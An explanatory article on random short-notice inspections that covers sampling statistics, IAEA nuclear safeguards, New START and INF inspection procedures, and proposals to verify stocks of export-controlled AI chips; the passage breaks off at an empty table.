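# Random short-notice inspections: how a few checks can support claims about a total stock

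## What random short-notice inspections are meant to show

A random short-notice inspection is a check on a small, randomly chosen part of a large stock. Inspectors announce their choice shortly before they arrive, so the owner has little time to move anything. The method developed in nuclear safeguards and in the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and by 2023 researchers were proposing it for the specialized processors that train AI models. Inspectors check one item in a hundred, or one in a few thousand, and use the results to draw a conclusion about the whole stock.

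Inspectors need random short-notice checks when a stock is too large to count and its owner might be lying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It had more than 1,400 sites to cover, an average of about two visits per site that year. The gap between what exists and what inspectors can check is even wider for AI chips. Millions of export-controlled chips change hands every year, and ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* argues that American officials could never track each one by hand.

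They also can't simply take the buyers' word. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. This wide range mostly shows how little anyone outside the trade knows about where the chips are.

### A warehouse and 1,000 machines

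Suppose a warehouse owner has promised to keep certain machines there and not sell them, and says the warehouse holds 1,000. These machines are the *stock*, meaning all the items of one kind that a claim is about. An *item* is the unit the inspector checks, here a single machine. The owner also gives the inspector a *declaration*, which states how many items there are and which shelf each one is on. The declaration must be final before the inspector chooses what to check, because otherwise the owner could remove any empty shelves the inspector picked.

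The inspector draws shelves at random from a numbered list called the *sampling frame*. The source of this list matters a good deal. It is often copied from the declaration, but it can also come from somebody else, such as the factory that sold the machines.

A *defect* is an item that is missing, fake or different from what the owner declared. A few dozen checks are unlikely to find one missing machine among 1,000, so someone has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. Suppose that ten missing machines would make no difference but 100 would. Then 100 is the *violation threshold*, the smallest number of missing or excess items that the inspections are designed to find. Setting the threshold requires a judgment about harm that can't be derived from statistics.

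The *detection probability* is the chance that the inspections find at least one bad item if a violation of the threshold size exists. If 100 of the 1,000 machines are missing, a random check of 30 shelves has about a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. That chance falls to about 26% if ten are missing and 3% if one is missing.

The first figure, 96 percent, is the probability that 30 checks would expose a loss of 100 machines. People often misread it as the probability that an owner who passes is honest. After finding 30 machines on 30 shelves, the inspector can say that either fewer than 100 are missing or the checks missed the gaps by an unlikely chance.

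All this assumes that the inspector will recognize a defective item when she sees it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) splits detection probability into the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of identifying it as defective. An inspector who only counts items will miss a convincing dummy, even if she drew her sample well.

The last term is the *notice period*, the time between naming the place to be inspected and the inspectors' arrival. With a week's warning, an owner can borrow machines from a friend to replace any that are missing, but an hour is probably too short for that.

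An inspection can be short-notice, random, or both. The IAEA uses "short notice inspection" for a routine visit with less warning than its standard agreement provides for, "random inspection" for a routine visit on a randomly chosen date, and "short notice random inspection" for a visit that is both. In these terms "random" refers to the date, whereas in the warehouse example the shelf was random. A full scheme may well randomize both, so that the owner can't predict when the inspectors will come or what they will look at.

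### Three different claims

Suppose that the inspector finds all 30 machines in place. It is tempting to report that the owner has 1,000 machines, as declared. But that report would run together three claims:

1. The declared items are where they should be.
2. The declared sites hold nothing extra.
3. Nothing exists anywhere else.

A random sample of declared items can by itself support only the first of these. An item missing from the list cannot be drawn. If the owner has another 500 machines behind a partition, or 5,000 in another town, the odds for the 30 checks do not change. The inspector might notice the partition as she walks past, but she would not have found it through the sample.

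How much this matters depends on how the owner would want to cheat. If the owner promised to keep the machines and not sell them on, cheating would leave declared machines missing, and checking a sample of declared items is the right way to detect that. If the owner instead promised to own no more than 1,000 machines, a cheat would keep the declared 1,000 in order and put the surplus somewhere not on the list. A sample of declared items could then be clean whether the owner was complying fully or exceeding the limit massively.

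To test for extra items at declared sites, inspectors have to randomly select places instead of items, including rooms and shelves that the owner declares empty. Everywhere else, there is no list to select from, so inspectors need other evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how, in nuclear safeguards, some of this evidence comes from voluntary tips by national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. The inspectors also analyze their own information, then investigate a suspect site.

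The IAEA separates much the same claims in its objectives. For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement covering all of its peaceful nuclear activities, the agency aims to detect diversion of declared material from declared places, undeclared production or processing at those places, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The comparison with the warehouse is inexact because a nuclear plant can make new material as well as store it. The agency also distinguishes the *correctness* of a declaration from its *completeness*, since a declaration can be correct in every line and still leave out a building.

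The IAEA's yearly conclusions cover either all of a state's nuclear material or only the material it has declared. According to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the results for 2025, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful activities. For another 63, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was anything undeclared. All 138 had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. For 32 states without the protocol, the conclusion also covered only declared material. In a statement to the agency's board, the European Union's diplomatic service called such protocols indispensable for assurance that undeclared material is absent (EEAS (2026)).

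Inspectors need both a declaration and access to support even the narrowest claim, that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) says it warned the government that it could not reach this conclusion without declarations and the access to verify them.

The gap between the claims narrows when someone other than the owner writes the list. Suppose the factory's books show that it built exactly 1,000 of these machines and sold them all to this owner. If the sample then suggests that nearly all 1,000 are on their shelves, few are left to be anywhere else. The sample still supports only the claim about listed items. The claim about the total stock also depends on the factory's books being accurate and on no other factory making the machines, so both need checking. Chips may suit this method because a handful of companies sell most of them. CNAS's *Preventing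 AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) accordingly proposed a registry of exported chips as the list from which inspectors would draw.

### Random or targeted, routine or challenge

Random selection gives every item on the list a known chance of being chosen. In the simplest case, every item has the same chance. Targeted selection sends inspectors where violations are suspected, such as to a buyer with no business history or a warehouse with trucks outside at three in the morning. If the suspicions are well founded, targeted selection finds more violations per visit than random selection.

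A targeted inspection that finds nothing clears the places inspectors visited but provides very little evidence about the others, because nobody knows how the suspicious places relate to the rest of the stock. A clean random sample does provide evidence about the rest, even if the inspectors have no idea how the owner might cheat. Random selection is also harder to game, because an owner who works out what makes inspectors suspicious can avoid looking that way but can't predict a fair draw. Predictability is a reason to be wary of fixed-interval sampling, which the IAEA lists alongside random sampling. If inspectors check every fifth item, for example, an owner who learns the starting point knows all the other choices as well.

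Inspectors can combine the two. They divide the stock into *strata*, parts that they sample separately because the risk or the type of item differs, and draw at random within each, sampling more heavily where they have more cause to worry. CNAS suggested a similar approach for chips, with more inspections for risky buyers and fewer for trusted firms. It also suggested exempting small purchases, for example of eight chips or fewer. The statistics remain valid under heavier sampling, provided that the analysis allows for the different rates. But a clean result provides no evidence about the exempted chips, because they had no chance of being selected.

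Routine and challenge inspections differ in the right of access. The inspected side agrees to routine inspections in advance as part of the normal program, usually at declared sites and up to a yearly limit. A challenge inspection responds to a particular doubt and may go beyond the declared sites. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is a special inspection, which the agency can request, after consulting the state, when it finds that the information from the state, including the state's own explanations, is inadequate. The additional protocol also provides for "complementary access", which the agency may use selectively or to resolve a question, but not "mechanistically or systematically" to verify what the state has reported.

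Many routine inspections are not random. Inspectors can use a routine visit to check the site that worries them most, or come on the same date every year. Challenge inspections are targeted almost by definition. The statistical argument in the warehouse example therefore applies only to routine inspections that are random.

### Who inspects

Three inspecting bodies recur in the literature, and they differ in what they count and who has agreed to let them in. The IAEA inspects on behalf of its member states. It counts items such as uranium cylinders and fuel assemblies in states that have signed safeguards agreements with it. Besides counting, the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running in 2025, according to Xinhua. These let inspectors rely on an earlier check without repeating it in full.

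The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each checked the other's compliance with their arms treaties. Some treaties relied only on satellites and other intelligence. Under others, chiefly the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, START and New START, each side also reported the number, types and locations of all its treaty-limited weapons, and regularly checked the other's report by satellite and on the ground. Baker notes that the work on the ground was mostly simple measurement. Because these treaties set ceilings or bans, inspectors worried mainly about extra missiles rather than missing ones.

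rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, as the office that implements American export controls on dual-use technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS enforces US law, not a treaty. According to CNAS, it made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021. Roughly a tenth were checks on buyers before BIS granted a license. The rest were *post-shipment verifications*, visits to see whether an exported item is where, and with whom, it should be. CNAS wrote that, as of 2023, BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be. In terms of the warehouse example, it had inspectors but no declaration, and without a declaration an inspector cannot tell a missing chip from one that was never meant to be there.

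### AI chips and where they sit

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models by doing enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Manufacturers usually mount several chips, often eight, in a *server*, a computer in a metal case that slides into a rack. A *cluster* is a group of servers joined by a fast network so they can work on one job together. A *data center* is a building that houses one or more clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

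According to CNAS, the vast majority of export-controlled chips sit in large data centers, which helps inspectors because the list of addresses is fairly short. But the chips are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase. CNAS even thought it practical for owners to mail single chips to a US government office for inspection.

The choice of item to count also affects what inspectors can detect. If they count servers, they will miss the removal of one chip from an eight-chip server, because the server is still on its shelf. The IAEA calls the equivalent in nuclear safeguards a partial defect, where some of the declared material is still present, as opposed to a gross defect, where all or most of it is gone. Inspectors who count chips would detect the missing one, but they have to open the server's case.

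The number of inspections stays manageable because the uses that most worry governments require a great many chips at once. In 2023 CNAS estimated that developing a general-purpose model at the frontier took thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. It therefore set its violation threshold at 10,000 smuggled chips, roughly one large training cluster, and accepted that the inspections would miss most smaller cases.

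## How many items must be checked

In the warehouse example, 30 checks had a 96% chance of exposing a loss of 100 machines out of 1,000. An inspector can use the same calculation in reverse to work out how many shelves to check, if she knows how large a loss matters and how sure she needs to be of catching it.

### The chance of finding nothing wrong

The inspector misses the loss only if every shelf she checks is full. With 100 machines gone, 900 of the 1,000 shelves are full, so her first shelf is full with probability 900/1,000. If it is, 899 of the remaining 999 shelves are full, so her second is full with probability 899/999. The fractions continue in this way down to 871/971 for the thirtieth shelf. Their product, about 0.04, is the chance that all thirty shelves are full, so she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one gap.

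In general, if a stock of N items contains d defects and the inspector checks n items, the chance b of missing every defect is

b = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

and the detection probability p is 1 − b. This is one case of the *hypergeometric distribution*, which gives the odds for draws without replacement, meaning that nobody checks the same item twice. As the IAEA (1982) notes in its technical manual on safeguards statistics, detection becomes certain once the sample is larger than the number of good items. In the warehouse that would take 901 checks.

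The formula assumes that every shelf is equally likely to be drawn and that the inspector recognizes every defect she sees. If she draws whole buildings instead of shelves, an owner can put all the defects in one building, and her chance of finding one then depends on how many buildings she visits. The formula also treats the stock as fixed, but Dresher (1962) pointed out in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that someone may tamper with it before the draw to make detection less likely.

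When the sample is only a small part of the stock, the fractions barely change from one draw to the next, and a simpler formula will do. Let f be the defective share of the stock. Each check finds a good item with probability of about 1 − f, so n checks in a row all find good items with probability of about (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

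where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% chance of catching a 5% loss, the inspector needs ln(0.10)/ln(0.95) = 44.9 checks, which she rounds up to 45.

The size of the stock does not appear in this formula because each check has a 5% chance of hitting a gap whether the warehouse holds 1,000 machines or 1,000,000. Forty-five checks give a detection probability of 90.6% in the smaller warehouse and 90.1% in the larger one. Size matters much only when the stock is so small that the sample includes a large share of it.

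### A share of the stock or a number of items

All this holds only if the violation threshold is a share of the stock. Often the threshold is a fixed amount, such as 50 machines or enough plutonium for one bomb, which becomes a smaller share as the stock grows. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of detection under each kind of threshold.

| Items in the stock | Checks to detect a loss of 5% | Checks to detect a loss of 50 items |
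|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 449 |
| 1,000,000 | 45 | about 45,000 |

The two kinds of threshold require the same number of checks for a stock of 1,000, because 50 items are 5% of it. In a stock of a million, 50 items are one in 20,000, and inspectors would have to make about 45,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one of them. For large stocks, then, the number of checks needed is fixed if the threshold is a share of the stock, but if it is a number of items, inspectors must check a fixed fraction of the stock, here about 4.5%.

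People often confuse a percentage loss with the loss of a fixed number of items, which usually makes inspections look more informative than they are. Checking 45 items can test a stock of any size for a 5% loss, but 5% of a million items is 50,000. If losing a few hundred would be enough to do serious harm, finding nothing missing in a sample of 45 provides almost no evidence about that danger. CNAS's threshold of 10,000 smuggled chips is a number of items, so a sample designed around it has to grow as the stock of exported chips grows.

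For thresholds of this kind there is a convenient formula, which comes from looking at the draw from the other side. Suppose the inspector has already chosen her n shelves, and the d gaps then fall at random among all N. Any one gap misses her sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them miss it with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing the violation, gives

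n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula to plan its samples. It slightly overstates the number of checks because it allows two gaps to fall on the same shelf, which can't happen. The manual offers a correction, replacing the N outside the brackets with N − (d − 1)/2. The error is small. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in every case relevant to safeguards the exact calculation needs the same number of samples or up to three fewer. They suggest using the exact version where samples are expensive.

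### From kilograms to containers

In nuclear safeguards, the harm depends on the weight of missing material, but inspectors sample containers. The IAEA therefore has to convert that weight into a number of defective containers.

The calculation starts with the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's glossary lists it as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

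The number d is the threshold weight divided by the weight in each item. One of the manual's examples is a store of 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, a reactor fuel material made from plutonium and uranium, with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty 8/0.375 = 21.3 containers, or 22 in practice. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing the theft, the formula gives 360 × (1 − 0.05^(1/21.3)) = 47.2, so they check 48 containers.

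Another example is a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each holding 20 kg of low-enriched uranium. The threshold is 1,500 kg of uranium, which at 5% enrichment would contain 75 kg of uranium-235. At 20 kg per item, 1,500 kg corresponds to 75 defects, which requires a sample of 470. This is nearly ten times as many checks as the powder store needs, but it covers only 4% of the plant's items, compared with 13% of the powder containers. The powder store needs a larger share checked because a significant quantity of plutonium fits into far fewer containers, which leaves fewer defects to find.

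In both examples, the thief takes everything from as few containers as possible. This is the worst case for a sample because it leaves the fewest defects to find. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* makes the same assumption in its model.

A thief could instead skim a little from many containers. If he took a fifth of the uranium from each item, he would have to tamper with 375 items in the fuel plant, and by the manual's calculation a sample of 96 would probably include one of them. But the inspectors would need instruments precise enough to detect that a fifth was missing. Safeguards planners therefore use quick tests on a large sample and more precise measurements on a smaller one. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann extend the same formula to several levels of measurement, each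 more sensitive than the last and applied to fewer items.

The division also assumes that every item holds the same amount, which Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, called generally invalid to some extent. If the 360 powder containers average 0.375 kg of plutonium but 16 of them hold 0.5 kg, the thief can get his 8 kg by taking those 16 instead of 22 average ones. The planned sample of 48 would then catch him about 90% of the time, not 95%, and inspectors would need to check about 60 containers to restore the 95% chance. They could instead put the heavy containers in a separate stratum and sample it more intensively.

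The threshold is open to dispute. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an expert advisory group proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, and the agency accepted them as such. Cochran's organization, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. In the powder store, that would cut the threshold to 1 kg, which a thief could get from three containers. The formula would then give a sample of 243 out of 360, about five times the original number. Disagreements about bomb design can thus affect the inspectors' workload far more than refining the statistics would.

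### What a clean sample rules out

So far the inspector has chosen a threshold and worked out the sample size from it. After a clean result, she may also want to work out how large a loss the inspection could have missed.

By the *rule of three*, if n checks find nothing wrong, then with 95% confidence the defective share is below about 3/n. The rule comes from the same formula, in which n checks all miss a defective share f with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. The 30 clean checks in the warehouse put the missing share below 10%, 300 would put it below 1%, and 3,000 below 0.1%. For 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3.

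The rule applies only if the sample contains no defects. With one defect, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n. The IAEA plans for what it calls zero acceptance, in which a single defect counts as detection, because this keeps the sample as small as possible. But a single defect may be a clerical error. If 1% of an honest owner's records were wrong, 45 checks would find at least one discrepancy about 36% of the time, so someone must be ready to investigate discrepancies.

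Under this rule, making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many checks, and even a bound of 0.1% allows 1,000 missing items in a stock of a million. In the warehouse of 1,000 machines, 22 checks give a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 100. Detecting a loss of ten with the same probability takes 205 checks, a loss of two takes 684, and a loss of one takes 900, because a sample of 90% of the shelves has a 90% chance of including any particular one. Sampling therefore reduces the inspector's work very little when she needs to detect the loss of only one or two items.

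The statistician Herbert Solomon made an early case for sampling in arms control in "The Use of Sampling in Disarmament Inspection," a chapter in Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). The book is about whether inspectors could police a treaty that banned the production of major weapons.

In his own report in the same volume, Melman argued that no inspection system could guarantee full compliance, but that a system could work without doing so if it made evasion extremely difficult. He also set something very like a violation threshold by estimating that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, allowing for about half of them to fail or be shot down. Producing that many would take between 40,000 and 80,000 person-years of work. A cheat would have to conceal activity at many points at once, while the inspectors needed to watch only a few. Melman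 was writing about factories and workers rather than stored items, but the reasoning is much the same, because a violation large enough to matter leaves many traces and the inspectors need to find only one.

### What "90% confidence" means

Suppose 45 random checks find nothing missing, and the inspector reports with 90% confidence that less than 5% of the stock is missing. The 90% is the chance that 45 checks would find at least one missing item if 5% of the stock were gone. Like the 96% for the first 30 checks, it is not the chance that the owner is honest.

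To say how likely the owner is to be cheating, she also needs a *prior*, an estimate of that probability from before the inspection. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance that the owner had sold 5% of the machines, and an 80% chance that he had sold none. Imagine 1,000 owners like him. About 200 are cheating, and the inspections catch 180 of them, which leaves 20 cheats with clean results. The 800 honest owners also have clean results. Of the 820 owners who pass, 20 are cheating, or about 2.4%. This is Bayes' theorem applied to inspection, and with a prior v it reads

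probability of a violation after a clean sample = vb / (vb + 1 − v)

The calculation is even simpler with odds. If a sample has a 90% chance of detecting a violation, a clean result divides the odds of a violation by ten. Here the odds were 1 to 4 before the inspection and are 1 to 40 after it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. An inspector who initially put the chance of cheating at 2% would lower it to about 0.2% after the same clean sample, while one who started at 80% would lower it to about 29%. Two governments that disagreed about a rival before the inspection will therefore still disagree afterwards, though both should be less worried. This is a good reason to report the detection probability separately, because the governments can agree on it without first agreeing on how far to trust the owner.

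The 2.4% also depends on how many machines the inspector assumes a cheating owner would have sold. If the owner would have sold only 2.5% of them, 45 checks would miss the loss about 32% of the time, and a 20% prior probability of cheating would fall only to 7.4%. For a loss of one or two machines in 1,000, the probability would hardly change. The inspector can therefore be fairly sure that there was no large violation while knowing little more than before about small ones.

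### Adding up several draws

Inspectors rarely rely on a single draw. They sample several strata on the same visit and make repeat visits. If the draws are independent, the chance of missing the violation in all of them is the product of the chances of missing it in each one.

The IAEA manual gives the example of a uranium fuel plant with 67,730 items in seven strata. Inspectors check 994 items in total, with enough in each stratum to give a 95% chance of detection if the whole 1,500 kg is missing from that stratum alone. Suppose the owner instead takes 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and the remaining 300 kg from three of the others. He has a 30% chance of escaping detection in each of the two largest strata, and a chance between 74% and 85% in each of the other three. To go undetected he has to escape in all five, and the probability of that is the product of the five chances,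 4.4%, which is slightly below the 5% that the planners allowed.

A thief gains nothing by spreading the theft across strata, because the formula bases each stratum's sample size on the amount of material it holds. Each stolen kilogram therefore adds about the same risk of detection wherever it comes from. The manual derives almost the same sample sizes by using game theory to find the best inspection plan against a thief who knows the rules.

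The arithmetic for repeated visits is the same. If each round misses the violation with probability b, then k rounds all miss it with probability b^k. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of checking fresh reactor fuel intensively enough to have a 50% chance of detecting gross defects at one inspection. Two such rounds would raise that chance to 75%, and four would raise it to 94%. In the Bayesian example, a second clean round with 90% detection would cut the odds of a violation from 1 in 40 to 1 in 400, a probability of about 0.25%.

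Dividing the same number of checks among more visits does not increase the chance of detection. In a large stock with 5% missing, 14 checks give a slightly better than even chance. Four visits with 14 checks each give a 94% chance, and so does a single visit with 56. Spreading the checks over a year is still useful, because a visit in January provides no evidence about machines sold in March.

The multiplication is valid only if inspectors make a fresh random draw each time and the violation is still there when they return. If they go back to the same shelves, later rounds provide no information about the others. An owner who refills the gaps before each visit can pass any number of rounds, and a dummy that fools an inspector once will probably fool her again.

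Repeated rounds also take time, and the harm may occur before inspectors detect a violation. According to the IAEA's glossary, a state that has made all its other preparations could make finished weapon components from plutonium metal in seven to ten days, from pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks, and from low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. Cochran objected in 2005 that the agency's one-month target for detecting the theft of unirradiated plutonium was longer than the conversion would take, and that actual inspections were less frequent than the targets implied. With four inspections a year, each with a 50% chance of detection, a state that took plutonium metal the day after one inspection could have its components ready more than two months before the next.

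## How short notice keeps a stock in place until inspectors arrive

The calculations so far assume that nothing moves between the draw and the check. Suppose the warehouse owner has sold 100 of his 1,000 machines, and the inspector sends him the numbers of her 30 shelves the evening before she comes. On average, three of those shelves are empty. He spends perhaps an hour filling them with machines from shelves that aren't on her list, and in the morning she finds 30 machines on 30 shelves. Her chance of catching him has fallen from 96% to zero.

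The owner has little to move because the sample is small. An owner who had sold 50,000 machines out of a million could pass a check of 45 shelves by moving two or three machines. An owner with too many machines would instead have to remove the surplus from the chosen place, but the effect on the inspector's odds is the same.

An inspector can make it harder for the host to rearrange a stock before a check by naming the shelves as late as possible and by having all movement stop once she has named the building. The missile treaties used both methods. Inspectors named a site, the host stopped all movement there, and the inspectors said which missile they wanted to see only after they arrived.

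### From notice to count under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* sets out. The treaty and its protocol laid down this order of events:

1. The two sides exchange data on the number, type and location of all the weapons that the treaty limits, with a serial number for each missile and bomber.
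2. Each side notifies the other when weapons move between facilities or leave the factory, so the data stay current.
3. The inspecting side gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team will land at one of two agreed airports. It does not yet say where the team wants to go.
4. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the site in writing.
5. Within one hour of the naming, the host freezes the site.
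6. The host brings the team to the site within 24 hours of the naming and has one more hour for briefings.
7. The inspectors choose what to look at, and compare what they find with the data.

During the freeze, the host may not remove missiles or anything large enough to hold one. At missile bases, it also may not open silo doors or work on warheads. The rules leave a gap at bases with several separate areas. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the roads connecting them do not count as part of the site, so a vehicle on one of these roads is subject to neither the freeze nor inspection until it enters an area under inspection.

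Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges, where inspectors counted weapons not in service or confirmed that the host had destroyed or converted them.

At a missile base, the host's escorts handed over a written statement of how many warheads each missile carried before the team leader picked one missile. The host therefore had to commit to a figure for every missile on the base before learning which one the inspectors would open. The host could put a separate cover over each warhead, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without learning anything about their design. The inspectors could also pick one launcher that the host had declared empty, and read the serial numbers of missiles in storage.

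A host could have tried to spoil an inspection by sending most of a base's missiles away on exercise. So if fewer than half of the base's land-based missiles were present, the team leader could choose another site served by the same airport, or fly home without using up one of the year's inspections.

The host still knew more than a day ahead that a team was coming, and the team's choice of airport ruled out the sites attached to the other one. But to be safe, the host would have had to prepare every remaining site for inspection. The treaty also let a team go straight from one site to a second, which made it riskier to borrow missiles from a neighboring base. However, each side could conduct only one inspection at a time in the other's territory, so it could never check the lending and borrowing bases simultaneously.

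### What a truck can cover

How much notice is too much depends on how long it takes to bring in replacements. Suppose the warehouse owner has a second, full warehouse, and the inspector now names only the building in advance, choosing her 30 shelves after she walks in. He can't tell which of his 100 gaps she will find, so he has to fill as many as possible. He keeps three trucks at the second warehouse. Each carries 20 machines, travels at 60 km an hour, and takes two hours to load and two to unload.

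The table shows how many gaps are left when the inspector arrives, followed by her chance of finding at least one.

| Distance to the second warehouse | 8 hours' notice | 12 hours' notice | 24 hours' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 40 gaps, 71% | 0 gaps, 0% | 0 gaps, 0% |
| 300 km | 100 gaps, 96% | 40 gaps, 71% | 0 gaps, 0% |
| 1,500 km | 100 gaps, 96% | 100 gaps, 96% | 100 gaps, 96% |

Twelve hours' notice is too long if the warehouse is an hour away, but short enough if it is 25 hours away. If the owner hired two more trucks, a single convoy could fill all 100 gaps, and both of the 71% figures would drop to zero. The 96% figures would not change, because in those cases no truck arrives in time. A notice period is therefore safe only if it is shorter than a single trip, including loading and unloading, because an owner with enough trucks could fill every gap during a longer one.

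If a freeze starts one hour after the naming, every figure in the table returns to 96%, even if the inspector takes a day to arrive. Until she arrives, though, the freeze is only a promise, because the owner has to enforce it. It still makes any truck movement during that time a violation, whereas without a freeze a truck arriving at a warehouse would count as an ordinary delivery.

Missile bases are harder to restock than warehouses. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), a study from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, estimated that Russia needed about 12 hours to put warheads back on one SS-18, a large silo-based missile. The two closest of the four SS-18 bases were about 300 km apart. If a convoy covered 500 km a day, the pace the study assumes for inspectors travelling by road, the trip would take about 14 hours. Moving and loading the warheads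 would therefore take about 26 hours, slightly longer than the 24 hours New START gave the host country to get inspectors to the site.

Surplus warheads are the more serious problem because removing them requires no journey. If crews could take warheads off as fast as the study assumed they could put them on, a base might remove the surplus from eight missiles in the day before the inspectors arrived. The ban on opening silo doors therefore had to take effect within the hour.

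### Quotas in three treaties

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five. Inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before landing, named the site four to 24 hours after landing, and had to reach it within nine hours of naming it. New START doubled the notice before landing to 32 hours and extended the travel limit to 24 hours, partly because bad weather had made teams late. Both treaties froze movement from the site within an hour of its naming, so the longer periods weakened inspections only a little if the host obeyed the freeze, but much more if it didn't.

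START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and had a more elaborate system, with 12 types of inspection. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, counts 28 random short-notice inspections a year among them. Ten were to count warheads, and three were for places that no longer held treaty weapons. The other 15 were to check the exchanged data or to visit "suspect sites", which were a small number of places listed in advance, unlike the targets of challenge inspections. Mobile missiles were subject to extra inspections because hidden missiles might join them during an exercise. After the missiles returned, inspectors could randomly select up to 40% of the bases involved, according to an official analysis of the treaty posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

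American officials said that the 18 inspections under New START were worth as much as the 28 under START I, because a Type One inspection combined two tasks that the older treaty had kept separate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supported the treaty, added that inspectors now had 35 sites to cover instead of 70. It quoted Admiral Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. That is true only if each Type One inspection counts as two, since the number of visits per site rose by only about 30%, from 0.40 to 0.51.

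Neither figure matters much to the sampling argument, because the odds depend mainly on how many missiles the inspectors open, and both treaties limited that to ten a year. Each check could reveal more under New START, however. START I assigned a standard number of warheads to every missile of a type, and inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more than that number. Under New START, they compared the actual number on a particular missile with the number declared for it.

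Each side made all 18 of its permitted inspections in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By February 2018 the two countries had made 252 in total, according to the Arms Control Association, which equals the full quota of 18 a year each for seven years. Over the same period they exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, or about 58 for every inspection. Inspections had reached 328 when the covid-19 pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

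### Random visits or a sensor on the door

Edenburn and Trost studied whether random visits were the best way to monitor a silo. Under START II, a further treaty that never took effect, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in 1997 to remove the warheads from certain missiles by the end of 2003 and destroy the missiles by the end of 2007. For four years, Russia would have had missiles without warheads that it could secretly rearm. The study examined the 154 SS-18s and assumed that Russia could rearm eight a day.

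At that speed, Russia would have finished in 19 days. Ten inspections a year, the START I quota for counting warheads, would have had slightly less than a 25% chance of discovering the rearming before it was finished, because in most cases no inspection would have fallen within those 19 days. The first inspection after that would have been certain to find a rearmed missile. Slower cheating is easier to catch: if Russia had rearmed one missile a day, the same ten inspections would have had a 50% chance of discovering it by the time 88 missiles were ready.

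The study then set a stricter goal of a 90% chance of discovery before Russia had rearmed 30 missiles, about a fifth of the force. The number of checks required depends on whether a check can reveal past cheating. A satellite can't see into a closed silo, so it has to catch a crew at work. If crews rearm eight missiles a day and each takes half a day, about four of the 154 silos are open at any moment, and a look at one silo has a 2.6% chance of finding it open. Reaching 90% takes 88 looks in less than four days, so the study estimates that satellites would need roughly 9,000 looks a year. An inspector who opens the silo, or reads a sensor that records whether the door has moved, can also detect past cheating, so about 2,000 visits a year are enough.

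| Method | Checks a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
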